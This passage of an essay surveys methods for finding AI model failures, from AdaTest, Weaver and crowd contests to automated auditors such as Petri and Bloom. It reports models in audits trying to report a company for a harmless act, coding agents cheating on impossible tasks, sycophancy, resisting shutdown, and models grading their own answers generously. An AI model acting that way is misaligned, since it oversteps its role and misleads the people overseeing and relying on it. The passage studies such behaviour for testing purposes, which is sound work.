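This lets testers use real messages that nobody has labelled, and it would work for the missing X-ray too. A tester could ask what fracture is visible, first with the image and then without it. If the model names a fracture both times, the tester knows it has failed without needing a radiologist.

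Tests that only compare a model's answers across different wordings miss errors the model makes every time. A model that recommends walking to the car wash in every wording would pass. Paired questions like the couch and the lamp avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer to both versions, but someone has to establish those answers. Both methods also require a person to think of what to change.

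### A model that proposes tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, present AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to help testers think of new cases. The tester starts with a few tests on a topic. The language model (GPT-3 at the time) writes dozens of similar ones, the system under test runs them all, and the tester reviews only those most likely to be failures. The tests the tester keeps become examples for the next round.

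Successive rounds of suggestions can lead a tester from a near miss to a failure. One participant started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave zero probability of being positive. A suggested sentence about pizza scored 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94, meaning the classifier mistook a negative sentence for a positive one.

Ten people with a background in machine learning used both AdaTest and CheckList to test a sentiment classifier and a text completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In a second trial, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a moderation filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that showed the filter's output while they typed. They always used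 AdaTest second, so practice explains part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice increased the rate by a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

Both trials measured speed within topics the researchers had chosen, and the experts received four sample tests for each topic. Someone who starts AdaTest with four questions about X-rays could well get a hundred more, all assuming that there is an image. However, two members of a team building software to spot tasks in emails used AdaTest for an hour and found failures on topics they had never considered, such as tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while".

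### A tool for choosing topics

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Weaver, a tool built on top of AdaTest that helps testers choose a topic. The tester types in a subject, and Weaver uses a language model to answer 25 kinds of question about it, such as what types of it exist and where it is located. The tool then shows a varied selection of the answers, and the tester can expand any of them. If the tester starts with "pedestrian", the question about location might well produce someone in the middle of the road, a case that Uber's software design left out.

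Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could tell what position a text takes on feminism or climate change. Each spent half an hour on one subject with Weaver and half an hour on the other without it, and had AdaTest's suggestions in both sessions. With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more distinct groups. But they found about 11 failing tests with or without Weaver.

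Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help testers find more failures in a longer session, because testers without it had started returning to their earlier ideas. That seems likely, but the testing phase lasted only 25 minutes. So far the trial shows that Weaver makes people's lists longer and more varied, which is useful only if the extra entries eventually expose failures.

The researchers also checked Weaver's suggestions against concepts that people had listed without it or that had appeared in earlier studies, and found that the suggestions included 91% of them. This is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well Weaver covers situations that nobody had listed. Many of the missing concepts were combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries, and Weaver had usually suggested both parts separately.

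Weaver also narrowed people's thinking in some areas. Participants who used it rarely tested statements about women in science and engineering, while participants without it often did. It probably makes sense for testers to write down their own ideas before opening the tool.

### Paying strangers to find confident errors

A company can also ask people who had no part in designing the tests. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, described a contest of this kind in 2011. They wanted to find hate speech that a web filter had classified as harmless. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the filter misses 5% of those, random checking finds one miss in every

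$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.05} = 20{,}000$$

pages. They therefore paid people up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the filter, with the most for errors in which the filter was confident.

In the first designs, players had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had blocked, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the filter was wrong. The researchers then ran separate contests for the two kinds of error and tied payment to the filter's confidence.

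In the final version of the contest, the filter had misclassified 27% of the pages players submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in a human-checked sample that deliberately included many uncertain cases. For a filter that detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These comparisons slightly overstate the contest's advantage, because players saw the filter's verdict before submitting and could discard pages it had classified correctly, which were not counted. The severity of the errors is more convincing evidence. The filter had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors from the contest, whereas the errors in the sample were mostly cases it was uncertain about.

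*Beat the Machine* needed trusted people to verify every claim, which adds to the cost. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) replaced the players with an algorithm that divides the data into regions and searches those where confident errors seem most common. The algorithm can only search data that somebody has collected. Vandenhof and Law later brought people back by summarising a model's behaviour as simple rules and challenging workers to find exceptions. Shown a rule such as "if the distance is short, walk", many people would immediately think of errands that need a car.

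### Public reports and testers from other backgrounds

Some outsiders report failures for free. The car wash question and Humanity's First Exam both started from social media posts. Such reports can include cases that no professional tester would have tried.

Popular posts are also likely to favour failures that are funny and easy to see. A chatbot that sends someone to a car wash without a car makes a better joke than a bill that is wrong by a few pence or an invented sentence in the minutes of a long meeting, which readers may not even notice. A test suite built from such posts would probably have too many riddles and too few dull errors. A contest gives its organiser more control over the mix of cases, although the 2011 players went for whatever was easiest until the rules stopped them.

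Testers' backgrounds affect the quality of their tests. In the AdaTest trial with the moderation filter, half the participants were progressives and half were conservatives, and everyone wrote comments for both sides. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked six other people whether they could imagine posting the comments meant to represent their own views. These judges accepted comments by real members of their side about twice as often as comments by people from the other side. There were only six judges, but the result suggests that a team can't rely on imagining what users unlike themselves would write.

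In another case study, a bilingual speaker with no technical training looked for gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translations and found four by hand and 32 with AdaTest in a 20-minute session. The tool made the search much faster, but a team with no Portuguese speaker couldn't have recognised the errors.

### Models that audit other models

Since 2025, developers have used AI for more of the process. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which uses three models. An auditor plays the user and invents any emails, files or tool results the scenario needs. The target responds as if the situation were real, and a judge scores the conversation. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenarios.

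When Petri gave models access to a fictional company's documents and a lot of freedom to act, some tried to report the company even when all it had done was put sugar in sweets. This would have been hard to guess, because most people would see at once that there was nothing to report. A tester studying whistleblowing could easily have left out the harmless version.

However, people still decide which scenarios to try. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and explains that most of the work goes into brainstorming, helped by real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The scenarios mainly test for conduct such as deception, sycophancy and resisting shutdown. A developer who used Petri would now test for the sycophancy that OpenAI overlooked in April 2025, but probably wouldn't test what happens when an upload fails.

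Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, takes one behaviour that a researcher has named and writes many scenarios to measure it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways, and the tool distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

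Other work tries to improve the search for new cases. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trained an auditor to create images and questions that a small vision model would get wrong. The trained auditor succeeded much more often than the same system did when it was only prompted, and it found weaknesses in skills such as reading clocks and comparing sizes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups individual failures into recurring patterns, so developers have more general problems to fix.

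The choice of auditor changes what these tools find. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for questions that would reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. In another test, several auditors ran the same scenarios on a model with a hidden instruction to grow more and more enthusiastic. On a ten-point scale, that model scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when one auditor ran the test, and about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

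An auditor's instructions also affect its results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. For one pair of models, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of ten when the auditor could read records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. Across the pairs, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor got only the benchmark's one-paragraph abstract. The auditors could apparently build the right situation once somebody had described the idea. Giving them a real codebase for inspiration lowered the scores for two pairs, one of them from 4.8 to 1.3. A low score from an automated audit may therefore mean only that the auditor didn't think of a good scenario.

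### Auditors that share the target's gaps

Limited direct evidence is more encouraging than one might expect about using a model to find problems it shares with other models, such as never considering that an image might be missing.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, tested an improved version of AdaTest with six people from a technology company. Three of them looked for false answers from a chatbot based on GPT-3. GPT-3 also generated the suggested tests. In half an hour they found an average of 19.6 failures each, about 12 of them from GPT-3's suggestions. The model could evidently help expose its own mistakes, since it can write a question without being able to answer it correctly.

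But the testers supplied many of the ideas. About half of those 12 failures came from sentences that a tester had written with a gap for GPT-3 to fill. Some ideas came about by chance, as when one tester asked simple arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. The study had only three people and no comparison group, so it can't show whether a different model would have made better suggestions.

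The experiment by Slater and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Without any extra material, Grok 4.5 elicited a fair amount of cheating from both of its targets, one of which was Grok 4.5 itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol elicited almost none from the same two. In this experiment, the model that shared the target's weaknesses was the better auditor. The result isn't conclusive, because Grok may have been more willing to set up a tempting situation, and a tendency to cheat is different from a gap in understanding.

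*Silencer* (2025), however, reports that models tend to do too well on mathematics and language benchmarks that they wrote themselves. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates two possible sources of such an advantage. A model may write questions that suit it, and it may grade its own answers generously. Models also seem to have little private knowledge of their own weaknesses. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used internal activity to predict which kinds of task a model would fail. The model's own activity was hardly a better guide than that of other models, with a difference in correlation of 0.09 and a margin of error that included zero.

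Using another company's model as the auditor doesn't guarantee an independent view. In Humanity's First Exam, different models often failed the same prompt. An auditor that fails the same prompt as the model it tests could still write the question if asked, but it might then mark a wrong answer as right.

Grading is thus where a shared gap probably does the most damage. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers some hope. It found that models often miss an error in their own output but catch the same error when it comes from outside. This difference averaged 64.5%, and a phrase that prompted the model to correct itself removed most of it. Such a phrase helps only when the model has the knowledge but fails to use it.

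Judges also disagree more than a single score suggests. Bloom's best judge correlated well with human scores (0.86), but on only 40 conversations, and the three judges that Slater and colleagues used agreed only moderately. For many skipped situations, developers don't need a model to judge the answers. Anyone can see that a description of a missing picture is wrong, so a company could pay ordinary people to check a sample. Those people would still need an "unsure" option, since even on everyday questions, the three people who tested GPT-3 each left about six answers undecided.
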